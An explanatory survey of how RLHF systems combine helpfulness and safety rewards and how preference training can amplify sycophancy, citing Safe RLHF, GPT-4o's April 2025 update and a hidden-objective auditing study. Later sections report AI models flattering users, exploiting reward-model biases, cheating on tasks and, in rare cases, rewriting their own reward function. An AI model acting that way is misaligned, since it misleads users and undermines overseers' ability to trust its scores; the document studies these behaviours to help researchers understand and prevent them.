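Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. On a set of mostly safety-related prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in human Elo ratings, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. But between rounds, the researchers collected new prompts on which the previous version had failed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to separating helpfulness from harmlessness.

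Two narrower comparisons test it more directly. In one, the researchers took the responses from the first round, collected a single overall preference for each pair, and trained a policy in the conventional way. That policy became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than the Safe RLHF policy's. This is decent evidence for using separate labels and separate models together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the separation, because two rankings and a safety label for each response contain much more information than a single overall preference.

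The other comparison kept both models but fixed the multiplier on the harm score in advance, at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 evaluated all of these policies. Very low and very high multipliers improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Multipliers of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier.

### Does the separation reach the policy?

The second result is odd, because in theory an adjustable multiplier shouldn't have an advantage over the right fixed one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the ideal policy for any fixed multiplier under the drift penalty:

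$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the ordinary RLHF solution for a single reward model that outputs $r - \lambda c$. Once the multiplier $\lambda$ in Safe RLHF stops changing, the ideal policy is one that a developer could have reached by fixing $\lambda$ at that value from the start.

The fixed weights may have done worse for more mundane reasons. The best weight may have been one the researchers didn't try, such as 0.7. Real training runs also stop short of the ideal policy, so the result depends on the path training takes. The formula for the fixed weights also doesn't divide by $1 + \lambda$, so at a weight of 100 the combined score would be so large that the drift penalty would have little effect. The adjustable multiplier is a good way to find a weight without running training seven times, but the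 policy still ends up maximizing a single combined score.

Both methods produce one number, but Safe RLHF gives cost the same weight $\lambda$ on every prompt, so enough helpfulness can outweigh any amount of harm. At $\lambda = 1$, a response with a reward of 10 and a cost of 5 beats one with a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. Llama 2's rule ignores helpfulness when the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15. This makes the objective context-dependent, and Meta wrote that dependence by hand instead of leaving a reward model to infer it.

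A context-dependent rule for combining the scores still gives the policy a single objective. For any one prompt, the rule ranks all the responses from best to worst, and a single network trained to reproduce the combined scores would lead to the same policy. To give the policy several independent aims, the training process would have to keep the scores apart, perhaps by leaving two responses unranked when each was better on one criterion. Neither Llama 2 nor Safe RLHF does this. Separating helpfulness from safety does improve the labels, and it lets developers change the trade-off without collecting new ones.

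The limit in Safe RLHF makes the policy's behavior on one prompt depend on the other prompts in training. The multiplier responds to the average cost over all the training prompts, so adding more red-teaming prompts would tend to raise it. The larger multiplier would apply to every prompt and could make the policy more cautious about questions unrelated to the new ones.

Averaging also weakens the limit, because low-cost responses can offset a high-cost one. Nineteen responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +16 average −3, which satisfies the limit in the later rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin for sampling error during training, then tests the finished policy on held-out prompts. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns no policy. This makes it unlikely that a policy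 breaches the limit undetected, but the limit still applies only to the average cost.

### Objections to the cost model

How well a cost limit works depends on the accuracy of the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cost model in Safe RLHF reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scores this response 0.80, and any score above zero counts as unsafe. It gives 0.70 to a response that calls social engineering dangerous and unethical and tells the user not to attempt it. The researchers presumably picked striking cases, but a policy trained against such a model would learn to avoid certain words, even in a warning.

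Pandit and colleagues also make a mathematical objection. If annotators rank five safe responses by harm, the response ranked most harmful is still safe, but its four comparisons with the others push its cost up. Five responses produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels and that a safe response can end up with a positive cost.

This objection doesn't seem to follow from the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both responses' safety labels in every pair, so the worst response's label counts four times. At a cost of zero, each of those four terms pushes the cost down with a gradient of one half, for a total of 2. Each comparison pushes it up with a gradient of less than one half as long as the other response has a lower cost, for a total below 2. The cost therefore settles below zero, at least for a model that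 can give each response any score. The objection would hold if each label counted only once.

Pandit and colleagues train their cost model only on safe and unsafe labels, not comparisons. They also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's responses in about 60% of comparisons. In their labels, anything that could help a malicious user is unsafe, whatever the user's apparent purpose. This standard is much stricter than most annotators would apply unprompted.

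The method from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues instead trains the cost model on comparisons alone, so the labels no longer determine what a score of zero means. Its statistical guarantee applies to the average score, but that score is measured from an arbitrary zero point.

### Setting the price when the model is used

Safe RLHF builds the trade-off into the policy's weights, so a developer who wants a stricter limit has to train again. LARA, a 2026 method from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several responses to each of a small set of calibration prompts, scores them for reward $r$ and cost $c$, and uses the formula for the ideal policy to estimate the average cost for any value of the cost multiplier $\lambda$. Since the average cost never increases as $\lambda$ rises, a binary search finds the lowest $\lambda$ that meets the limit. When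 a user sends a prompt, the system samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave a weight on harm of 0.6. In the earlier example, A then scores 1.8 and B scores 2.2, so the system would keep the cautious response. With a weight of zero, best-of-N chose very harmful responses, while a weight of 2 reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off of all the methods tested, so for now, being able to change the limit without retraining means accepting a worse trade-off. The weight also depends on the calibration prompts and may be wrong for users who ask different things.

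In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across all methods and settings. The scores from the dedicated reward and cost models had a correlation of 0.13. Asking a model judge about helpfulness and harmlessness separately may therefore not produce separate judgements, which matters because recent systems rely on model judges much more than those of 2023 did.

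### Combining rewards in 2025 and 2026

Developers still score several criteria separately, but DeepSeek's and OpenAI's published rules include neither Llama 2's threshold nor Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier. Developers also increasingly score responses using a language model with a written list of criteria instead of a network trained on human comparisons.

The simplest rule chooses the reward model from the prompt alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs and a safety model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response marked safe or unsafe. Every general query belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and gets the matching reward. This is Llama 2's switch without the 0.15 threshold, so the safety model never scores dangerous advice about cleaning a bathroom if the question is in the helpfulness set. Another language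 model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled the helpfulness pairs by judging each one four times with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the score.

OpenAI multiplies the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each response to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

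$$r = h \cdot s$$

A thorough answer that mildly breaks the safety policy might get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for a safe but general overview. A severe violation has a safety score of zero, so its combined score is zero however helpful it is. Explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives also raises the helpfulness score, so a bare "I can't help with that" no longer easily earns a high reward, as it could in Anthropic's early experiments.

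The product has no switch, so the reward depends less on guessing the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues show why that matters with two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, gave full details in response to one and refused the other.

They also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. But the new method changed the example answers as well as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores.

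Written rubrics take the separation further. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to recommend emergency care. A response that recommends emergency care and avoids the mistake, but misses the other two criteria, scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. A response that never mentions emergency care but meets the other three criteria gets the same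 score.

Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights may be brittle. They got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. On a test set of 1,000 medical conversations, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on ratings without a rubric. A model trained with rubrics written by people scored about the same, at 34.8%. But nobody can inspect how a judge weighs the criteria when it gives one overall rating, and the 0.73 correlation from the LARA experiments suggests that it may not judge them separately.

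A rubric, like the annotation guidelines in Skywork-Reward-V2, states the criterion explicitly, but a person or model still has to choose that criterion. In these experiments, a language model usually chose it.

Rubrics also give the policy new things to exploit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs its rubric writer to avoid criteria that a response could meet with templates, keywords or length alone. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a system that writes research reports, turns "partly met" into a yes or no so that half-finished work gets no credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merges the 20 to 30 small criteria in a rubric into two to five broader ones.

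*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs most clearly from the 2023 designs. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself judges responses using rubrics, replacing the reward model that output a score. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers, using only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek also replaced the stage that mixed different rewards in one training run. It now trains specialist models, each with its own prompts and rewards, and then trains the final model to imitate them on text that the final model generates. This last stage doesn't require weighting one specialist's reward against another's, but it still needs some way to determine which specialist the final model should imitate on a given prompt.

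## A small bias towards agreeing with the user, and what optimization does to it

Training pushes the policy towards responses with a high combined score, however the developer combines scores for helpfulness, safety and other criteria. If that score slightly favours agreeing with the user, the policy can end up agreeing far more often than annotators preferred. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what users believe even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on preference labels increases sycophancy.

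### From 60% to 98%

Written out in full, the ideal policy under the drift penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{k\,r}$ over the starting model's responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimization strength $k$ is the inverse of $\beta$, so the $\beta$ of 0.1 in earlier examples is a strength of 10.

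Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and guesses that it does. The starting model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them. If annotators prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time, the reward margin is again 0.405, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^k$.

| Optimization strength | Agreement, labels split 60/40 | Agreement, labels split 50/50 |
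|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% |

Above strength 1, the policy exaggerates the preferences in the labels. Evenly split labels produce no margin, so each response keeps its starting probability however hard the developer optimizes. A model that began by agreeing 70% of the time would still do so. An even split among annotators is therefore harmless here, and so is random label noise, which shrinks margins but doesn't create them. A mild bias that most annotators share changes the policy much more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that quality checks based on agreement between annotators don't remove this kind of bias.

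The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the muscle claim. If it agrees only 10% of the time, training at a strength of 10 still raises agreement to 86%. If it is already sure of the facts and agrees only once in a thousand responses, the same training raises agreement to about 5%.

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. If half of a model's responses agree with the user and half correct them, and every agreeing response scores slightly above every correction, best-of-4 returns an agreeing response whenever at least one of the four candidates agrees, which is 94% of the time.

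### The covariance theorem

Real models can agree or disagree in many ways, and the scores of those responses vary. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{k\,r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the change in how often the model agrees. The covariance on the right is positive when the starting model's agreeing responses tend to have larger values of $e^{k\,r}$ than its other responses. In the muscle example at strength 5, $e^{k\,r}$ is 7.59 for agreeing and 1 for correcting, so $Z$ is 4.30. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (7.59 − 1), or 1.65. Dividing this by $Z$ gives 0.38, so agreement rises from 50% to 88%.

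When $k$ is small, the exponential is close to a straight line, and only the average scores of the two groups matter. As $k$ grows, a few very high scores can dominate. To illustrate one of the paper's counterexamples with numbers, suppose all agreeing responses score 1, 95% of corrections score 0, and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. If half the responses agree before optimization, that share rises to 58% at $k = 1$, then falls to 26% at $k = 2$ and below 0.1% at $k = 5$.

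A similar theorem holds for best-of-N, but it uses a response's rank instead of the size of its score. With the same scores, best-of-8 selects a response that agrees with the user 81% of the time and best-of-64 only 20%, because a larger sample is more likely to include an excellent correction. So more optimization doesn't always increase sycophancy, even on a single prompt.

### When labels favour agreement

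Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to the labels with a single statistic. Draw an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ from the starting model, take the log-odds that an annotator prefers $y_1$, and average over all such pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences exactly and labels are unlimited, $B$ equals the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of corrections. The reward model then favours agreement on average if and only if $B$ is positive, in which case sufficiently weak optimization makes the policy agree more.

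Bradley-Terry rarely fits exactly, so they also prove a version of the theorem that tolerates some error, but its guarantee is fairly weak. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average, $B$ has to exceed 0.56 before the theorem guarantees a tilt towards agreement. A steady 60/40 preference gives a $B$ of only 0.405, which is too low for the guarantee, although it could easily produce a tilt anyway.

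A majority preference for agreement is also not enough to make $B$ positive, because $B$ averages log-odds rather than votes. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat every correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are such blatant flattery that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but $B$ is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so the average score favours correction.

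Agreement can increase under optimization despite that negative average, because optimization discards the blatant flattery and the remaining agreeing responses still beat the corrections. If half the responses agree at the start, agreement rises to 57% at strength 1 and 98% at strength 10. Suppose instead that the agreeing responses are all alike, and that one correction in ten beats them 99% of the time while the rest win only 40%. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons and $B$ is still −0.09, but agreement falls to 9% at strength 1. To predict the effect of strong optimization, a developer needs to know how the best corrections compare with the best agreeing responses, which neither the win rate nor $B$ measures.

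### How far real labels lean

Human labels seem to favor agreement with the user only slightly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then used those features to predict annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. At that upper limit, annotators would prefer the agreeing response 56% of the time, a margin of 0.24 in log-odds. Optimizing with a strength of 10 would then take a model from agreeing half the time to agreeing 92% of the time.

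In a later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with users. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The responses came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries designed to study diverse values.

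| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this bias is harmless. In HH-RLHF, the bias towards agreement was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 for an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response to invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, a larger margin than for valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't simply reward flattery, and that the bias depends on the dataset and the kind of claim.

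A reward model can learn a harmful rule even from harmless labels. The prompt includes the user's claim but doesn't establish whether it is true, so the model needs factual knowledge to distinguish agreement with a true claim from agreement with a false one. Without that knowledge, it may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a reward model on the labels to test it.

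Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since someone with a misconception will tend to like responses that share it. Nobody has tested this directly. But having someone else label the responses would not remove the problem entirely. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge responses to other people's misconceptions, without letting them look anything up. The workers usually preferred a truthful explanation to a persuasive false one, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

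### What reward models prefer

To measure reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a sycophancy test that Sharma and colleagues built. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, Shapira's team generated 64 agreeing responses by instructing a language model to support the user's stance, and 64 correcting responses by instructing it to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 responses.

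On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

A reward model indifferent between agreeing and correcting would favour agreement on about half the prompts, so these models leaned towards correction overall. The result is still troubling, since a good reward model should almost never prefer the wrong answer to a factual question. But some of the preference for agreeing responses may have had other causes. The two instructions probably produced different styles, and the reward models may have favoured the more encouraging tone, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't control for length.

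Some of the prompts are questionable too. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing would be right. One example prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a misconception. If many such prompts were included in the 30 to 40%, the figure overstates how often the reward models favoured errors.

The second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N on a different language model, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Agreement increased with N on prompts where the reward model favoured it and decreased on the rest.

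This confirms the predicted direction, though the prediction was fairly safe because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the winning responses. The more informative result is that a tilt measured on instructed responses carried over to another model's spontaneous ones.

Shapira and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. The measured tilt doesn't obviously explain this increase, because most prompts tilted towards correction. The increase on the minority of prompts may have outweighed the decrease on the rest, or the training may have rewarded something different.

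Their theory assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any response any score, and training that reaches the ideal policy. They accept that limited data, limited networks and reward hacking could all change the predicted effect.

### Does training amplify it in practice?

Results from full training runs are less consistent. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N on an earlier model, repetition of the poetry mistakes decreased. This doesn't contradict the covariance theorem, because the starting models and training prompts differed, but it does mean that nobody can predict the effect of training from the reward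 model alone.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the effect of a deliberate bias over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained one model to favour the value and another to favour its opposite. A separate language model scored the responses using written rubrics for these values. The rubric writer's instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded validating the user's views, and the social harmony rubric discouraged contentious corrections, even of factual errors.

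The difference in undeserved agreement between the two groups grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. This is the most direct evidence here that continued optimization strengthens a bias in the score. The effect was modest, with final rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had also picked values that seemed likely to produce it, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

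In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. They tested three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They used one benchmark each for abandoning correct answers under pressure, echoing users' opinions, and flattering people who ask for advice. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

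The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues explain how training changes the starting model's behaviour, but they don't explain where that behaviour came from. SmolLM3 already echoed users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. Other chatbots wrote many of the example answers used for fine-tuning, so the answers may also reflect those chatbots' own preference training.

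Still, Yang and colleagues' findings make it hard to treat amplification as the normal result. Using a pattern in each model's internal activations that tracks sycophancy, they found that the preferred responses in the training data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three model families. Yet most of the scores didn't rise. These models were trained with DPO or a variant of it, which doesn't use a separate reward model, and that may also affect how far a bias grows.

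### A penalty for agreement

If a developer can detect agreement with false beliefs, the obvious remedy is to subtract something from the score when it occurs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the optimized policy that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. For each prompt, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{k\,r}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses. In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is 0.405 at every strength, which exactly cancels the margin and brings agreement back to 50%.

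It doesn't go below 50%, because the method only prevents an increase. The method would therefore do very little for a model like SmolLM3, which was highly sycophantic before preference training. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes too much computation at scale, so the researchers propose a single average penalty. They didn't test either version. They warn that agreement is often implicit and hard to detect, and that a policy under optimization may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

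### One rule, opposite answers

Suppose one user tells a chatbot that rent control works, another says that it fails, and the chatbot agrees with both. The chatbot's answers contradict each other, but $B$ can be positive for both prompts, in which case the reward model consistently scores a response higher for agreeing with the user.

Endorsing the user's opinion can meet the first section's definition of a coherent objective, because the outcome has the same description in every prompt and a policy that always ranked it first would be consistent. Contradictory answers are therefore poor evidence that conflicting labels have left a model without a stable objective, since the model may have learned a context-dependent objective that nobody intended. Real reward models follow this rule only partly, though, since those in the experiments above preferred correcting the user on most prompts.

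Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, looked for this pattern in moral judgements. They used 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, each told once from each side. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks about the same evening. A model counts as sycophantic if it tells both people they were not in the wrong. DeepSeek's model did this in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43% in the ordinary chat interface.

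Klem and Peters say that siding with both people requires inconsistent moral judgements. The verdicts are inconsistent, but a simple rule such as "the user is not at fault" would produce them. A model that rarely blames anyone would also produce them, and the test can't distinguish the two. Asking about each conflict with neither person as the user would help. The difference between interfaces also matters because companies often add their own instructions to the chat version, so how strongly a model follows the rule may depend on text that users never see.

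The forum's users do blame people, so a model that clears everyone contradicts some of their judgments. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that Klem and Peters adapted. It found that eight models, on average, affirmed behaviour in 42% of the cases where the forum had condemned it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

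OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's more detailed follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

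Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

Reweighting alone could have this effect, even if each signal's scores stayed the same. With invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 higher than a correction. If the weights are 80% and 20%, the combined score favours correction by 0.2. At 60% and 40%, it favours agreement by 0.1. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or correct, optimization with a strength of 10 makes it agree 12% of the time under the first weighting and 73% under the second.

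OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard behaviour evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial than to the testers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

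The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users reward agreement, a model that agrees more will do better in both training and the trial. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release, even when user trials look good.

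The incident supports the idea that another reward can offset a bias towards agreement and hide it until the balance shifts. It also shows that a worse model can get good user ratings. It can't show how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that each change may have contributed, and published neither the weights nor any measurement of sycophancy before and after.

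Memory is a plausible alternative cause. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by placing a short profile of an invented user just before that user's question. Without any retraining, undeserved agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI had tested its changes separately before combining them, but those tests didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, so they probably couldn't have shown which change was responsible.

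## What trained models acquire: a hidden-objective experiment and tests of consistent choice

A chatbot that sides with every user may be following one general rule, or it may have learned hundreds of separate habits that produce similar behavior. Only a general rule would still apply in situations that training didn't cover, so researchers can look for one by training a model on some cases and testing it on others. They can also collect thousands of choices from a model and check whether a single ranking explains them.

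### Exploiting a bias without practice

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, gave a model a hidden objective. They listed biases that reward models supposedly have, each tied to a particular context, and trained the model on documents stating that these biases exist and that models exploit them. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases on the list. The model also exploited the biases held out of this second stage.

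Two invented biases illustrate why that matters, one towards mentioning lighthouses in travel advice and one towards ending spreadsheet help with a proverb. Training a model on the first would not by itself teach it the second, because the two have nothing in common and neither makes an answer better. The only connection is the claim in the documents that reward models score both highly. If a model adds proverbs without being trained to, it is probably using that claim, and the simplest description of its behaviour is that it does whatever it expects the reward model to score highly. That aim meets the first section's definition of a coherent objective, even though the answers look like a jumble of quirks, because "the reward model gives a high score" describes the outcome in the same way on every prompt. Agreeing with each user, whatever the user believes, is a simpler rule of the same kind.

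The experiment shows that a model can unify many context-dependent biases under one aim, but not that ordinary training produces such an aim, because the researchers supplied the connecting idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the policy scores without explaining them, so the policy would have to infer what the reward model scores highly. This is more plausible than it once was, because text on the internet now includes many papers about reward models' bias toward length and flattery. The held-out behaviour may also have been imitation of the models described in the documents, which exploit these biases, rather than an attempt to get a high score. One could test this by stating in the prompt that the reward model now penalizes proverbs, since a model that seeks high scores should then stop using them.

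Studies of reward hacking find some transfer without a prepared list of biases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, though in fewer than 1% of cases. According to the review, such a curriculum may not arise naturally. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on one task also cheated on two sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set. Cheating probably transfers more easily than a preference for lighthouses, because similar shortcuts may work in many tasks.

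### Conflicting opinions that become a general lean

An experiment on political and social opinions comes closer to the problem of conflicting labels. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They reworded each training question in 25 ways and mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions, from all one group to all the other. They then trained three base models, which had learned only to predict text, on each mixture.

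On the questions covered by training, the models' answers became more lopsided than the data. This is partly because a model that always outputs its most probable answer will give one group's answer every time, even if it assigns that answer a probability of only 70%. But the pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

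The lean also carried over to questions left out of training, although it was weaker there and levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. So the models learned something more general than a list of answers. But unlike lighthouses and proverbs, a party's positions already appear together in ordinary text, so a model could easily recognize the pattern and extend it.

Liu and colleagues started from Llama models that already favoured one party. A further round of DPO on evenly mixed opinions barely changed that lean, as the theory in the previous section predicts for evenly split labels, but supervised fine-tuning on the same mixture brought the models back to the middle.

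The order of training also affected how stable a model's political lean was. An intervention called Override flipped 58% of answers in models that had been neutral after both the first and final stages of training, compared with 2% in models that had leaned Republican after both. A final score alone may therefore not show how stable a preference is.

### Fitting one scale to thousands of choices

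In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for coherent preferences in language models without deciding in advance what the models' aim would be. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented every pair in both orders.

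They then gave each outcome a normal distribution of utility and predicted choices with the formula that Siththaranjan and colleagues used for reward models, in which the gap between two means counts for less when the spreads are wide. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance that the model chooses the first is 76%. The researchers fitted the means and standard deviations to the observed choices and asked new questions mostly about pairs whose means were close. If the fitted scale also predicts choices that were left out of the fitting, one ranking accounts for the model's answers reasonably well.

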